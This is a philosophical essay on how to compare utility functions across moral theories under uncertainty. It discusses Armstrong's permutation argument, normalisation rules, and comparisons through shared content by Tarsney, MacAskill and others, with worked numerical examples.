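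1. A positive rescaling and a shift, which leave all preferences unchanged, give u and v the same list of values over the options.
2. The agent can then treat u and v as a single function, w, on a relabelled copy of the options. She knows w, but not which label each option leads to.
3. This is ordinary uncertainty about the consequences of her choices.
4. Under ordinary uncertainty about consequences, an agent should maximise expected utility.

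With credence p in u and q = 1 − p in v, she should therefore maximise p·u + q·v on the matched scale.

The five-option example shows how the second premise works. Suppose the labels are five prizes worth 3.5, 3, 2, 0.5 and −1. The agent knows what each prize is worth but has two hypotheses about which option leads to which prize.

| Option | Prize if u is right | Prize if v is right |
|---|---|---|
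| a | First (3.5) | Fifth (−1) |
| b | Second (3) | Third (2) |
| c | Third (2) | Second (3) |
| d | Fourth (0.5) | First (3.5) |
| e | Fifth (−1) | Fourth (0.5) |

Choosing b is now like holding a ticket that wins the second prize with probability p and the third with probability q. The ticket is worth 3p + 2q, which equals p·u(b) + q·v(b).

In general, write i(s) for the label that matches option s, and let w give that label the value u(s). The permutation ρ satisfies u(s) = v(ρ(s)), so v(s) = u(ρ⁻¹(s)), where ρ⁻¹ is the permutation run backwards. If u is right, s leads to the label i(s). If v is right, it leads to i(ρ⁻¹(s)). The expected value of s is therefore

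p·w(i(s)) + q·w(i(ρ⁻¹(s))) = p·u(s) + q·v(s)

Armstrong's post makes a small error here by using ρ instead of ρ⁻¹ in the second map. In the example, ρ sends e to a, so an agent certain of v would choose e, expecting it to lead to the first prize. But v assigns e only 0.5 and is highest at d. Using ρ⁻¹ fixes this and doesn't change the conclusion. In the mirror-symmetric case the error makes no difference, because the permutation is its own inverse.

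### What the redescription adds to symmetry

In the earlier case of X, Y and Z, the redescription gives an agent with 49% credence in u and 51% in v a reason to choose Y over Z, which symmetry alone did not. Y leads to a prize worth 3 on both hypotheses, while Z has a 51% chance of a prize worth 4 and a 49% chance of one worth 1, for an expected value of 2.53. In an ordinary gamble, it would be a mistake to choose Z over a certain 3 merely because Z is more likely to turn out best.

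The same reasoning counts against the random dictator rule. When there are two utility functions, the rule in effect squares the credences, but people don't square the probabilities of prizes when choosing between lottery tickets.

MacAskill and colleagues have a reservation about the fourth premise. They worry that maximising an expectation can require someone to pursue an option that has almost no chance of a good outcome, which they regard as a problem for decision theory in general, under both moral and empirical uncertainty. The problem is less severe in permutation cases because the matched functions have the same range. If the agent has 99% credence in u and 1% in v, then v can reverse the ranking of two options under u only when their utilities under u differ by less than 1/99 of that range. The fourth premise is therefore safer here than in most discussions of moral uncertainty,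 and the second and third need more scrutiny.

### Something for nothing

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt suspected him of "getting something for nothing" by moving from a kind of uncertainty we don't know how to handle to one we do. He thought there must be a hidden assumption, and guessed it lay in how Armstrong paired the options with their labels. He expected the advice would usually change if the agent started from a different pairing.

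Armstrong replied that the advice is the same under that pairing and any other, and that he had left this out of the post to save space. He is right. If the agent names the prizes to suit v instead of u, each option leads to its own label when v is right, and the labels a to e have v's values of −1, 2, 3, 3.5 and 0.5. When u is right, option a leads to label d, which is worth 3.5. Option a is therefore worth 3.5p − q, as before. Any other renaming works the same way, because the values are reassigned along with the names.

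However, this shows only that the names are harmless, not where the common unit came from. The redescription works equally well with other units. Suppose the agent starts with 10v + 7, the disguised form of v. She can imagine ten prizes, five worth what u gives the options and five worth what 10v + 7 gives them. If u is right, her options lead to the first five prizes, and if v is right, they lead to the other five. This too looks like ordinary uncertainty about consequences. But she now maximises p·u + q·(10v + 7), so she switches from c to b when her credence in u is 90.9% instead of 50%.

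We could redescribe any two utility functions in this way, on any scales. The permutation case is special only because, on the matched scale, both hypotheses involve the same five prizes. To prefer that scale, the agent needs the further premise that *each prize is worth the same whether u or v is right*. That is, u's favourite option is as good if u is right as v's favourite is if v is right, and likewise down the list. Cotton-Barratt correctly suspected a hidden assumption, but he guessed a different one.

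This premise would be easy to accept if the prizes were real, since a watch is worth the same whichever of two boxes it turns out to be in. But the first prize in the example is only a name for the top of a list. It stands for a if u is right and for d if v is right, and these may be very different acts with very different results.

A contract could pay either $100 or €100 whatever the exchange rate. Each payment is constant in its own currency, but they can't both be constant in value if the exchange rate might change. An agent has to know which measure of value stays fixed before she can call a prize the same in every state of the world. Matching the lists provides one such measure, as the dollar does, but it doesn't show that the measure is the right one.

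### Apples, people and chickens

Two years later, a similar question came up without any permutation. In *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, Leong (2019) suggested that if you discovered that apples were twice as valuable as you had thought, you could pretend you had received twice as many. One reply pointed out that twice as many apples are not usually twice as valuable. Leong answered that if their value grew with the square root of their number, you could pretend to have four times as many. This translation works only because Leong had assumed from the start that the apples were worth exactly twice as much.

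The mathematician Scott Garrabrant showed that without such an assumption, the average comparison between two values depends on which one you hold fixed. Suppose you give equal credence to the hypotheses that a human life is worth the same as a chicken's and that it is worth a million times more. If you set the value of the human life to 1 on both hypotheses, the chicken's life is worth 1 on the first and 0.000001 on the second, so on average the human life is worth about twice as much. If you set the chicken's life to 1 on both, the human life is worth 1 or 1,000,000, so on average it is worth about 500,000 times as much. Garrabrant concluded that you can treat uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty, but only after choosing a normalisation.

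Another participant proposed fixing the unit by asking how much you would pay to save a life on each hypothesis. Garrabrant replied that this was just normalising on the dollar. When the suggestion changed from money to effort, Armstrong answered that range normalisation could count as a formal version of this, since it measures what you could achieve by dedicating yourself entirely to one goal. He agreed with Garrabrant about the problem, and said that he and his colleagues had tried to develop a theory for such questions without finding a nice answer. So Armstrong did not regard redescription as a general solution, and the permutation argument has to rely on something particular to matching lists.

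### One function for several people

Economists have tried a version of the same redescription to compare the wellbeing of different people. The idea goes back to Harsanyi. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) examines it in detail. In its example, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. We might suppose that each also has preferences between eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. These are *extended preferences*. If everybody had the same ones, a single utility function would cover every combination of person and meal, and its unit would apply to everyone.

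Greaves and Lederman find nothing incoherent in extended preferences, but they deny that everyone would share them, even if fully informed and rational in the ordinary sense. People who value different things will also disagree about whose life is better. Requiring a rational person's preferences to match the facts about who is better off would secure agreement, but the preferences were supposed to explain those facts.

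Armstrong's w has a similar structure. It gives each combination of a theory and an option, such as "a, if v is right", a value on one scale. The agent may be able to form preferences over these combinations, but nothing in u or v determines what those preferences should be. If she ranks "a, if u is right" level with "d, if v is right", she has made the comparison herself.

At the end of their paper, Greaves and Lederman sketch an alternative they call *structuralist*. With a finite number of alternatives, we could treat two people as equally well off when each has an alternative at the same place in their own ranking. They offer this only as an idea worth exploring. It is generally crude, because it spaces the places evenly however strong anyone's preferences are. It is most plausible in a permutation case, where options at the same place in the two rankings also have the same gaps above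 and below them, as a proportion of the whole range. The permutation argument's hidden premise is structuralist, so the argument can't persuade someone who thinks that the shape of a theory doesn't settle how much is at stake.

### The same shape with twice the stakes

MacAskill and colleagues call one theory an *amplified* version of another if their utility functions have the same shape, meaning the same relative gaps between options, but every gap is larger in the first, so its stakes are higher. They believe a person can reasonably have credence in such theories, for reasons that concern the theories' claims about value and not the shapes of their utility functions.

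Suppose that in the five-option example v really has twice the stakes of u, so that the gap between its best and worst options matters twice as much. The agent should then maximise p·u + q·2v.

| Switch | Matched scale | v has twice the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| From d to c | 25% | 40% |
| From c to b | 50% | 66.7% |
| From b to a | 85.7% | 92.3% |

With 60% credence in u, she should choose b on the matched scale and c if the stakes on v are double. The values of 2v are −2, 1, 4, 6 and 7, which no longer match u's. The first premise allows her to halve them, because halving a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. This is harmless if the function represents only preferences over the options. But if the doubled values also record how much is at stake on v compared with u, halving them discards that information, and she can't recover it from the remaining premises.

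A defender of the argument could deny that there is any fact about which theory has more at stake, in which case the first premise discards nothing. But then there is also no fact that each prize is worth the same on both hypotheses, so the hidden premise is a convention the agent adopts, not something she knows about her options. She can still have a good reason to adopt it, such as wanting equally credible theories to have equal influence. But that reason would support the matched scale directly, without any mention of prizes.

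### A unit from symmetry alone

An agent can sometimes derive the hidden premise from symmetry. The earlier theories R, S and T gave the options A, B and C the values (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). Relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A turns R into S, S into T, and T into R. If she has a credence of one third in each theory, the three differ only in their names and those of the options, so a method that ignores names has to give them all the same scale.

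Suppose she drops T and has equal credence in R and S. Their lists still match, but the symmetry is gone. Moving the options along turns R into S, but it also turns S into T, in which she no longer has any credence. Swapping R and S doesn't restore the original situation either, because R assigns 0 to S's top option, A, while S assigns 1 to R's top option, C.

The random dictator rule is sensitive to this change. It gives each theory a scale of 1 when she considers all three. After she drops T, R's scale stays at 1 but S's falls to 0.5, so S counts twice as much as R, and C and A tie. On the matched scale, C would win by 1.5 to 1.

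We can extend any permutation case to a symmetric one by applying the permutation repeatedly until it returns to the first function. In the five-option example, this gives six functions, including u and v. If the agent had equal credence in all six, symmetry would give them a single scale. To use that scale for u and v alone, she has to assume that taking the other four functions seriously makes no difference to how u and v compare. That assumption is very close to individual normalisation, which the argument was supposed to support.

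For someone who already accepts that each function should be normalised on its own, the argument is sound but adds little to the agreement result. Someone who prefers a collective rule can reject the part of the hidden premise that goes beyond symmetry. The redescription doesn't refute this position, because it assumes equal units, which someone with this view would reject.

### Plans made of separate choices

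Someone who accepts structuralism might still think that the argument uses the wrong structure. The commenter who rejected Armstrong's symmetry axiom expected the utility of a real plan to be a sum with one term for each observation, each weighted by the probability of making that observation. The commenter denied that a permutation is a true symmetry if it scrambles these terms.

For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to see a red light or a green one. She has four possible responses to red and two to green, which makes eight plans.

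| Function | Values of the responses to red | Values of the responses to green |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 8 |
| v | 12, 8, 4, 0 | 2, 0 |

Each plan is worth half the sum of its two parts. On both functions, the eight plans are worth 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, in some order, so this is a permutation case. But we can't turn u into v by rearranging the responses to each light, or by exchanging the lights, which have different numbers of responses. The values match only because the parts happen to add up to the same totals. In the redescription, changing the response to green under u corresponds to moving two steps along the responses to red under v.

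On the matched scale, the agent should choose the response to red that is best under u if her credence in u is above 66.7%. A rule that accounts for the structure can lead to a different choice. If she measures median deviation separately for each light and averages the results, the scale is 3 for u and 2.5 for v, and the threshold rises to 70.6%. With 68% credence in u, she would choose the response that is best under u on the matched scale, but the one that is best under v with this rule.

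In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong also describes a policy as a combination of one policy for each world the agent might be in, but his rules use only the distribution of total values. This is a fair way to treat each function's ranking of the plans, because u and v already account for the structure when they assign each plan an expected utility, and the ranking depends only on that total. It is less convincing as a way to compare the two functions, since someone might reasonably think that the stakes in each situation are relevant.

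The commenter's objection narrows the argument without defeating it. A single decision with no observations to wait for has no structure of this kind to scramble. When a decision does have such structure, the agent could restrict itself to permutations that rearrange the responses to an observation or swap situations that are alike in probability and available responses. Fewer pairs of theories would then qualify, and qualifying pairs are already rare.

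### A copy that breaks the match

A much smaller change can also stop the argument from applying. Suppose the agent finds a second way of carrying out option a, with exactly the same result. The two lists then no longer match, so the first premise is false, even though she has learned nothing about what is valuable and has no new outcome to choose.

The obvious repair is to merge exact copies before comparing the lists. The second premise doesn't require a separate prize for each option, so both versions of a can lead to the first prize if u is right and to the fifth if v is right. This restores the matched scale, and the agent again switches from c to b at 50%.

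But this repair makes the rules disagree. If the copy counts as a full option, every individual rule except range normalisation moves the switch away from 50%. An agent who accepts the repair can't also say that every individual rule gives the right answer, unless she merges the copies before applying the rules or divides one option's weight between them.

Merging doesn't help with near copies either. If the second version of a were worth 3.4 on u instead of 3.5, it would be a distinct option, so the lists would not match. Yet this near copy seems no more relevant to the choice between b and c than an exact copy would be.

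### How far the conclusion reaches

If the agent accepts the hidden premise, the argument fixes her exchange rate in permutation cases, even when her credences are unequal and the plot has no mirror symmetry. All six individual rules produce that rate when they weight the options equally. The five-option example showed that the random dictator rule and range normalisation over the Pareto boundary do not, so accepting the argument means rejecting both as general methods.

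It gives her no reason to prefer one individual rule to another, since they differ only where the lists don't match. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong's later overview of his work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that they found no rule clearly better than the rest in every way.

The argument also does not show that she should normalise individually in other cases. Armstrong notes that a general method might normalise individually only on permutation problems. For example, an agent could use individual scales whenever the lists match exactly and the random dictator rule otherwise. Armstrong calls his argument "suggestive" rather than a proof.

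That method would be hard to defend. With 47% credence in u, it selects c in the original five-option example. If v's value for a falls from −1 to −1.1, the lists no longer match and the method switches to the random dictator rule, which selects b. Any fall, however small, would cause this switch, even though the agent's credence is far from the point at which either rule alone would select a different option.

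A better method would depart from individual normalisation gradually, for example by multiplying each function's individual scale by a factor that reflects how the functions conflict and approaches 1 as the lists approach a match. This would satisfy the permutation argument and still be collective almost everywhere. To rule it out, the agent would need a reason to think that other theories should never affect a function's scale, and matching lists can't provide one.

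## When theories can be compared by what they say

If two theories already share a unit, an agent doesn't need to match lists of values or measure their spread. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories that seem to share one. Both are forms of utilitarianism and agree completely about human welfare, but one counts only humans, while the other also counts animals and gives an animal's life half the value of a human's. Suppose the agent's options are three possible worlds.

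| World | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient creatures, after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

The obvious comparison makes a human life worth 1 on both theories. Range normalisation cuts it to 0.2 on the theory that includes animals. Suppose the agent has equal credence in the two theories and can save either one human or a group of animals. On the obvious comparison, she should save the human unless there are more than four animals. Range normalisation raises that threshold to 12, and variance normalisation raises it to about 11, even though the theories don't differ about humans and she has learned nothing new about animals.

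Abdullah, who has to choose among four grants, is unsure between two theories of this kind. The values in his table fit a shared unit, since cash transfers are worth 10 on both theories. If he uses the numbers as they are, disease control scores 12, and cash transfers and leaflets score 10 each. The rat experiments can't affect these scores, so he needs neither a Pareto boundary nor a disagreement point.

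### What a normalisation is for

Whether such examples count against normalising depends on what the agent wants from it. She might want a true account of how theories compare, a limit on the influence of high-stakes theories, or a working scale for theories that have no true comparison.

Normalisation fails here as an account of how theories truly compare. The agent makes no mistake if she believes that human lives matter equally on both theories, but all six individual rules imply that they don't. MacAskill and colleagues add the case of Meursault, who gradually becomes a nihilist. He stops believing that art has value, then that other people's welfare does, and finally that his own happiness does. Each view he adopts naturally seems to have less at stake than the one before. But if shape alone determines the stakes, his remaining values must grow to compensate each time he abandons one,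 until all the stakes vanish at once at the last step.

An agent who wants to limit the influence of high-stakes theories can accept all this. She knows that more is at stake on the theory that includes animals, and she scales it down on purpose. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that she has a good reason to do so. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, this hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be any less bad. MacAskill and colleagues think that high stakes are likewise no reason to scale down a moral theory, even when the result is uncomfortable. If total utilitarianism and a theory that counts only existing people agree on how much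 those people matter, at least tens of trillions of expected future lives are at stake on total utilitarianism, compared with 7 billion lives on the other theory.

If she finds this kind of fanaticism unacceptable, she could leave out the most extreme evaluations or take a weighted median. Either would address the problem more directly than normalisation, which scales up theories with little at stake as well as scaling down those with a lot.

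Normalising is easiest to defend when theories have no true comparison, because the rule then can't get the comparison wrong. MacAskill and colleagues use variance in these cases. But they need to know which theories are comparable, and they can't tell that from the theories' shapes either. They imagine two people, Abel and Beth, who are each unsure whether only pleasure has value, only achievement, or both. Abel is sure how pleasure and achievement would trade off if both had value, while Beth is sure that they would be incomparable. The pleasure-only and achievement-only theories each have the same shape for Abel as for Beth. Yet it seems reasonable for Abel to compare these two theories and for Beth not to.

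### Comparison through shared principles

Abel's reasoning is close to a method that Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, illustrates with the example of Clara. She is certain that consequentialism is true and that pleasure has value, but she isn't sure whether beauty has value too. On theory T₁ only pleasure counts, and on T₂ both do. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and let an aestheton be the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on T₂. If Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, a hedon is worth the same on both theories. With credence p in T₁, an option's expected value is therefore

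hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

Suppose she can fund either a clinic, which would produce 10 hedons, or a garden, which would produce 4 hedons and 24 aesthetons. The clinic scores 10 and the garden scores 4 + 24(1 − p), so she should choose the garden unless her credence in T₁ is above 75%. Under all six individual rules the threshold is 50%, as it is whenever there are only two options and two theories disagree about them. If her credence in T₁ were 60%, she would fund the clinic under any of those rules.

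Tarsney recognises that this works only if pleasure has the same value on both theories. Clara might accept T₁ only if there are objective moral facts, and T₂ only if morality consists in pursuing whatever we happen to value. Pleasure would then have value on both theories, but she would have no obvious reason to think that it has the same value on each.

A theory that values two goods can also connect two theories that each value only one of them. Suppose that option A offers Abel pleasure worth 100 and option B offers achievement worth 200, on the scale of the theory that values both. He has 60% credence that only pleasure matters, almost 40% that only achievement does, and a tiny credence in the combined theory. B then has the higher expected value, about 80 to 60, whereas under range normalisation A would win by 60 to 40. A theory he barely believes can set the exchange rate between two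 that he takes seriously because the rate comes from his conviction about how the two goods would compare, which doesn't depend on how likely he thinks it is that both have value.

Such connections can conflict. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with equal credence in three theories. The first assigns value to pleasure and knowledge, with a unit of one worth a unit of the other. The second does the same for knowledge and beauty. The third assigns value to beauty and pleasure, but with a unit of beauty worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value in every theory that includes it, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge, which is worth a unit of beauty, which is worth two units of pleasure.

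Tarsney's fuller account avoids the contradiction. It presumes that a good keeps its value only if other things are equal, and it requires the agent to have some belief that explains any change. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that she needs any such belief. They are right that shared content doesn't prove a comparison exists, but this matters less to someone like Clara, who already believes that pleasure matters equally on both theories and only wants to know what follows.

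Sometimes the content of two theories only narrows the possible exchange rates between them. Another of Tarsney's characters, Simone, is undecided between classical utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to people below some threshold of wellbeing. This theory might count the badly off for more than utilitarianism does, or everyone else for less. The reason for the double weight may settle which. The badly off count for more if fairness adds value to helping them, and everyone else counts for less if people who have enough lose some of their claim on others.

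If the theory has no further rationale, Tarsney suggests that helping the badly off is still worth between one and two times as much on it as on utilitarianism. If Simone has equal credence in the two theories, she should then help a badly off person when a better-off person would gain less than 1.33 times as much, and help the better-off person when they would gain more than 1.5 times as much. She needs a more exact rate only for cases in between.

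Shared principles can make a scale unnecessary. David, a deontologist, believes that an absolute prohibition applies whenever an act would more likely than not violate it. He must decide whether to kill Thomas, who threatens ten people but may be innocent. Suppose David thinks there is an 80% chance that Thomas is innocent and, independently, a 60% chance that morality forbids killing innocent threats. The chance of a violation is 48%, so he may kill Thomas. David can combine his factual and moral doubts this way without putting a number on how wrong killing is.

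### How the choice of anchor changes the scale

Pleasure is the anchor for Clara, and people often suggest using money or effort in the same way. The agent asks, for each theory, how much she should give to save a life if that theory is true. But as with the lives of humans and chickens, different anchors can produce different scales. Suppose that saving a life is worth $1,000 or 10 hours of work on a modest view of your duties to strangers, and $10,000 or 20 hours on a demanding view. If you can save someone for $3,000, you should keep the money on the modest view and give it on the demanding one.

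| What has a value of 1 on both views | Net value of giving, modest view | Net value of giving, demanding view | Give if your credence in the demanding view is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar | −2,000 | 7,000 | 22.2% |
| An hour of work | −20 | 14 | 58.8% |
| The life | −2 | 0.7 | 74.1% |

In the middle row, $3,000 is equivalent to 30 hours of work on the modest view but only 6 hours on the demanding one.

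The right anchor depends on what you are unsure about. If you doubt only how much you owe to strangers, and your own money matters equally either way, you should hold the value of a dollar fixed. If you don't doubt the value of a life but wonder whether your own comforts matter as much as you had assumed, you should hold the value of a life fixed. MacAskill and colleagues think that when two moral views differ on a single issue, the natural comparison leaves everything else unchanged.

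They don't think any one anchor will work for every pair of theories. For example, the choice between having a cup of tea and carrying on writing doesn't work as an anchor between average and total utilitarianism, though it might seem equally important whatever the moral truth is. On average utilitarianism, the value of enjoying the tea shrinks as the population grows, while on total utilitarianism it stays the same.

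An agent also can't find an anchor by looking for places where two theories agree about the relative sizes of some differences in value. Jacob Ross and Sepielli both suggested versions of this method, and MacAskill and colleagues show that it leads to contradictions. Their example uses a form of prioritarianism (which gives extra weight to benefits for people who have less) that values a life at the square root of its length. Annie and Betty are both 16, and anyone you save will live another nine years. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first. Each rescue is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit seems to equal nine utilitarian ones.

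If Annie and Betty were 64, the theories would agree in the same way. But each rescue would be worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit would equal about 16.5 utilitarian ones. Sepielli has since withdrawn the proposal. The theories agreed only about the relative sizes of gaps, which are part of a theory's shape, and this gave no reason to think that the gaps were the same size in both theories.

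Computer scientists face the same problem when they design software to act for users whose preferences are uncertain. A program can calculate an option's expected utility on each utility function the user might have, then average the results. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, warns that the resulting decisions depend on how the program represents each function. He uses the basic axioms of decision theory to examine when the method leads to sensible decisions, and what this implies for questioning users about their preferences. A user's choices between lotteries reveal only a utility class, so more questions of that kind can't fix the unit. The program could fix it by assuming that two particular outcomes differ in value by the same amount on every candidate function, but the user's choices can't confirm that assumption.

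### Theories that differ only in their stakes

Content can also distinguish theories that are identical after normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman who values everyone's welfare but thinks that her relationships give extra value to the welfare of her family and friends. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare is equally valuable, either because she decides that relationships add nothing (Benthamite utilitarianism) or because she decides that she has a morally valuable relationship with every human being (kinship utilitarianism). The two theories rank all options and lotteries in the same way. But on the kinship view, strangers matter as much as she used to think her friends did, so more is at stake than on the Benthamite view.

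Suppose she used to count friends five times as much as strangers, so a life is worth 1 on the Benthamite view and 5 on the kinship view. She has 20% credence in one of these views and 80% in a theory on which only lying matters and a lie has a value of −2 on the same scale. Telling a lie would save three people. She should tell it if the 20% belongs to the kinship view, since the expected gain is 0.2 × 15 = 3 and the expected loss is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. She shouldn't if the 20% belongs to the Benthamite view, since the expected gain is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. An agent who normalised by shape would have to act the same way in both cases.

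MacAskill and colleagues argue that these are different theories, partly because they give different reasons why killing is wrong and make different feelings appropriate. The woman might feel disappointed to learn that her friends matter less than she thought, but feel wonder at her new connection with strangers. In another example, Ursula used to think wrongful acts were ten times as bad as wrongful omissions and now thinks they are equally bad. She might be horrified at having let people die if omissions are worse than she believed, or blame killers less if acts are less bad.

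These contrasts make sense only if something, such as the value of strangers or the wrongness of killing, stays fixed while the person changes her mind. The argument therefore relies on the same sort of common ground as Clara's comparison, so someone who doubts either one can reject the other.

MacAskill and colleagues compare value with mass to explain what a difference in stakes could be. On one view in metaphysics, an object's mass is an intrinsic property, and facts about which objects are heavier follow from it. Doubling the mass of everything would then be a real change, even though no object would become heavier relative to any other. If choice-worthiness works the same way, doubling all of a theory's stakes is also a real change.

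Even so, an agent may not know how high a theory's stakes are. If she averages over several possible exchange rates between two theories, the result again depends on which theory's unit she holds fixed, so she needs a standard independent of both theories.

### Constructing a comparison or avoiding one

Some philosophers think comparisons depend on how it would be rational to act. Ross suggested that if it would be right to follow a theory with 10% credence over one with 90%, at least nine times as much must be at stake on the less likely theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this reverses the order of explanation. We think someone with 20% credence in Singer's view should give to the poor because we already see how much is at stake if he is right.

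Riedener's *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2019) also connects comparisons with action, but uses further norms to explain them. On his account, comparisons result from an ideal deliberation about what to do under moral uncertainty, guided by norms for forming beliefs, and they depend on facts about uncertain agents. One norm he discusses is conservatism, which says that we should change our moral beliefs as little as we need to. This could explain why someone who starts to take animals seriously should keep her view of humans. It is less clear what conservatism implies for the woman in the last example, who must change her mind about either her friends or strangers. Riedener avoids the metaphysics of a universal scale, but his account leaves comparisons indefinite wherever the norms are indefinite.

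In Jennifer Rose Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), an agent divides her credence among hypotheses about how much value each option has, rather than among theories. The hypotheses all use the same unit, so she can maximise expected value without comparing theories. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that this works once she has such hypotheses, but asks how she could justify them. He imagines a man who wonders whether he may eat fish. The man finds a blog on which Singer recommends one value function and an old manuscript in which the philosopher W. D. Ross recommends another. The man can ignore the theories behind the functions, but he still has no reason to think they use the same unit.

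Aboodi thinks a woman called Inti can solve this problem, because her uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. She gives the frustration of not eating the fish a value of −1 on both of her hypotheses. Eating it is worth 1 if animal suffering is negligible, and −6 if it matters as much as human suffering. With equal credences, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and abstaining has −1, so she abstains. She should eat the fish only if her credence that animal suffering is negligible is above 5/7, or about 71%. Aboodi points out that calling her hypotheses theories would make no difference. Her comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses around the same anchor, the value of that frustration, so avoiding theories is neither necessary nor sufficient for a justified comparison.

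Makins replaces the value a theory gives an option with how strongly the agent desires that option, supposing that the theory is true. He describes a lottery winner who has 40% credence in an impartial theory, on which giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to family is worth 10. On her other theory, these options are worth 40 and 60. The standard weighted sum favours the charity by 424 to 40. But she might not care about the difference that strongly, even if she were sure that the impartial theory was true. If her desires for the two options would be 50 and 30 on the impartial theory, and 20 and 60 on the other, family wins by 48 to 32. Makins argues that these desires already share a scale because they all belong to one person. His approach can also include moral codes that don't assign values, such as the Ten Commandments.

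The philosopher Richard Bradley denies that we can compare desires across different suppositions. Makins replies that we have no trouble comparing probabilities this way. For example, we can compare the chance of rain in London given rain in Leeds with the chance that someone has tuberculosis given a positive test. But probabilities run from 0 to 1 whatever we suppose, and desires have no such limits, so the analogy doesn't supply a unit for comparing desires. Makins has to assume that strength of desire is a real psychological quantity that we can compare across suppositions.

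His method best suits people who balance morality against other things they want. Someone who cares only about doing what is right would want her desires to match the moral stakes, so she would first need to know how those stakes compare.

Sceptics think that most or all theories have no exchange rate between them. Their most general argument is that a theory is only a ranking of options and lotteries, so its unit is arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues think this argument would rule out meaningful comparisons, such as the claim that Jane thinks extramarital sex is far worse than James does. A sceptic might answer that this claim only compares where the act falls in each person's ranking, perhaps above 40% of options for James and 20% for Jane. But this doesn't explain why even a modest credence that animals have rights seems a good reason not to order chicken.

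Tarsney's reply is more limited. Even someone with no moral doubts might find her duties to her country and her family incomparable, but that wouldn't make it irrational for investors to compare expected returns. Likewise, if some theories are incomparable, an agent can still compare others. A sceptic who thinks every rate is arbitrary still has a reason to adopt one and stick to it, because Gustafsson's argument shows that doing so helps her avoid dominated plans.

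### Combining comparable and incomparable theories

Someone who takes several theories seriously may find that some share a unit and others don't. She could add up the comparable theories first and then normalise the result against the rest, but MacAskill and colleagues show that this can go wrong. In the table, T₂ and T₃ share a unit, and T₁ isn't comparable with either. (In their version, T₁ only ranks the options, but evenly spaced numbers lead to the same result.)

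| Option | T₁ (credence 4/9) | T₂ (credence 2/9) | T₃ (credence 3/9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Averaging T₂ and T₃ by credence gives 8 for A, 10 for B and 12 for C. Normalising then stretches these gaps to match those of T₁. Since the combined theory has 5/9 of the credence, C wins. If the agent then loses all her confidence in T₂, T₁ has 4/7 of the credence and T₃ has 3/7. A now wins, even though the only theory she gave up ranked A top. Tarsney tentatively suggests weighing theories within each comparable group and then perhaps acting on the likeliest group. This leads to the same reversal.

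MacAskill and colleagues therefore tentatively recommend normalising in a single step. The agent pools the values that all the theories in a comparable group assign to the options, and divides them all by the standard deviation of the pool. She divides the values of each theory outside the group by that theory's own standard deviation, then adds up the results for each option, weighted by credence. A now wins both before and after she gives up T₂. For the two forms of utilitarianism in the opening example, the pooled standard deviation is about 170. Dividing both by 170 keeps a human life equally valuable on each. After the division, the standard deviation is about 0.28 for the theory that counts only humans and 1.27 for the one that includes animals, compared with 1 for any theory outside the group.

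The agent should shift each theory's values to an average of 0 before she pools them. Otherwise, adding 1,000 to every value on the theory that includes animals would raise the pooled standard deviation to about 588, even though it changes none of the gaps between those values. Both forms of utilitarianism would then lose more than two thirds of their influence relative to outside theories.

Tarsney found another problem, which arises when the agent is also unsure about the facts. If the columns for T₂ and T₃ represent a single theory in two possible states of the world, its expected values are again 8, 10 and 12, and normalising them causes the same reversal. MacAskill and colleagues are inclined to respond by treating each combination of a theory and a state separately. The agent would then average over risks on every theory, including one on which she should consider only the worst possible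 outcome.
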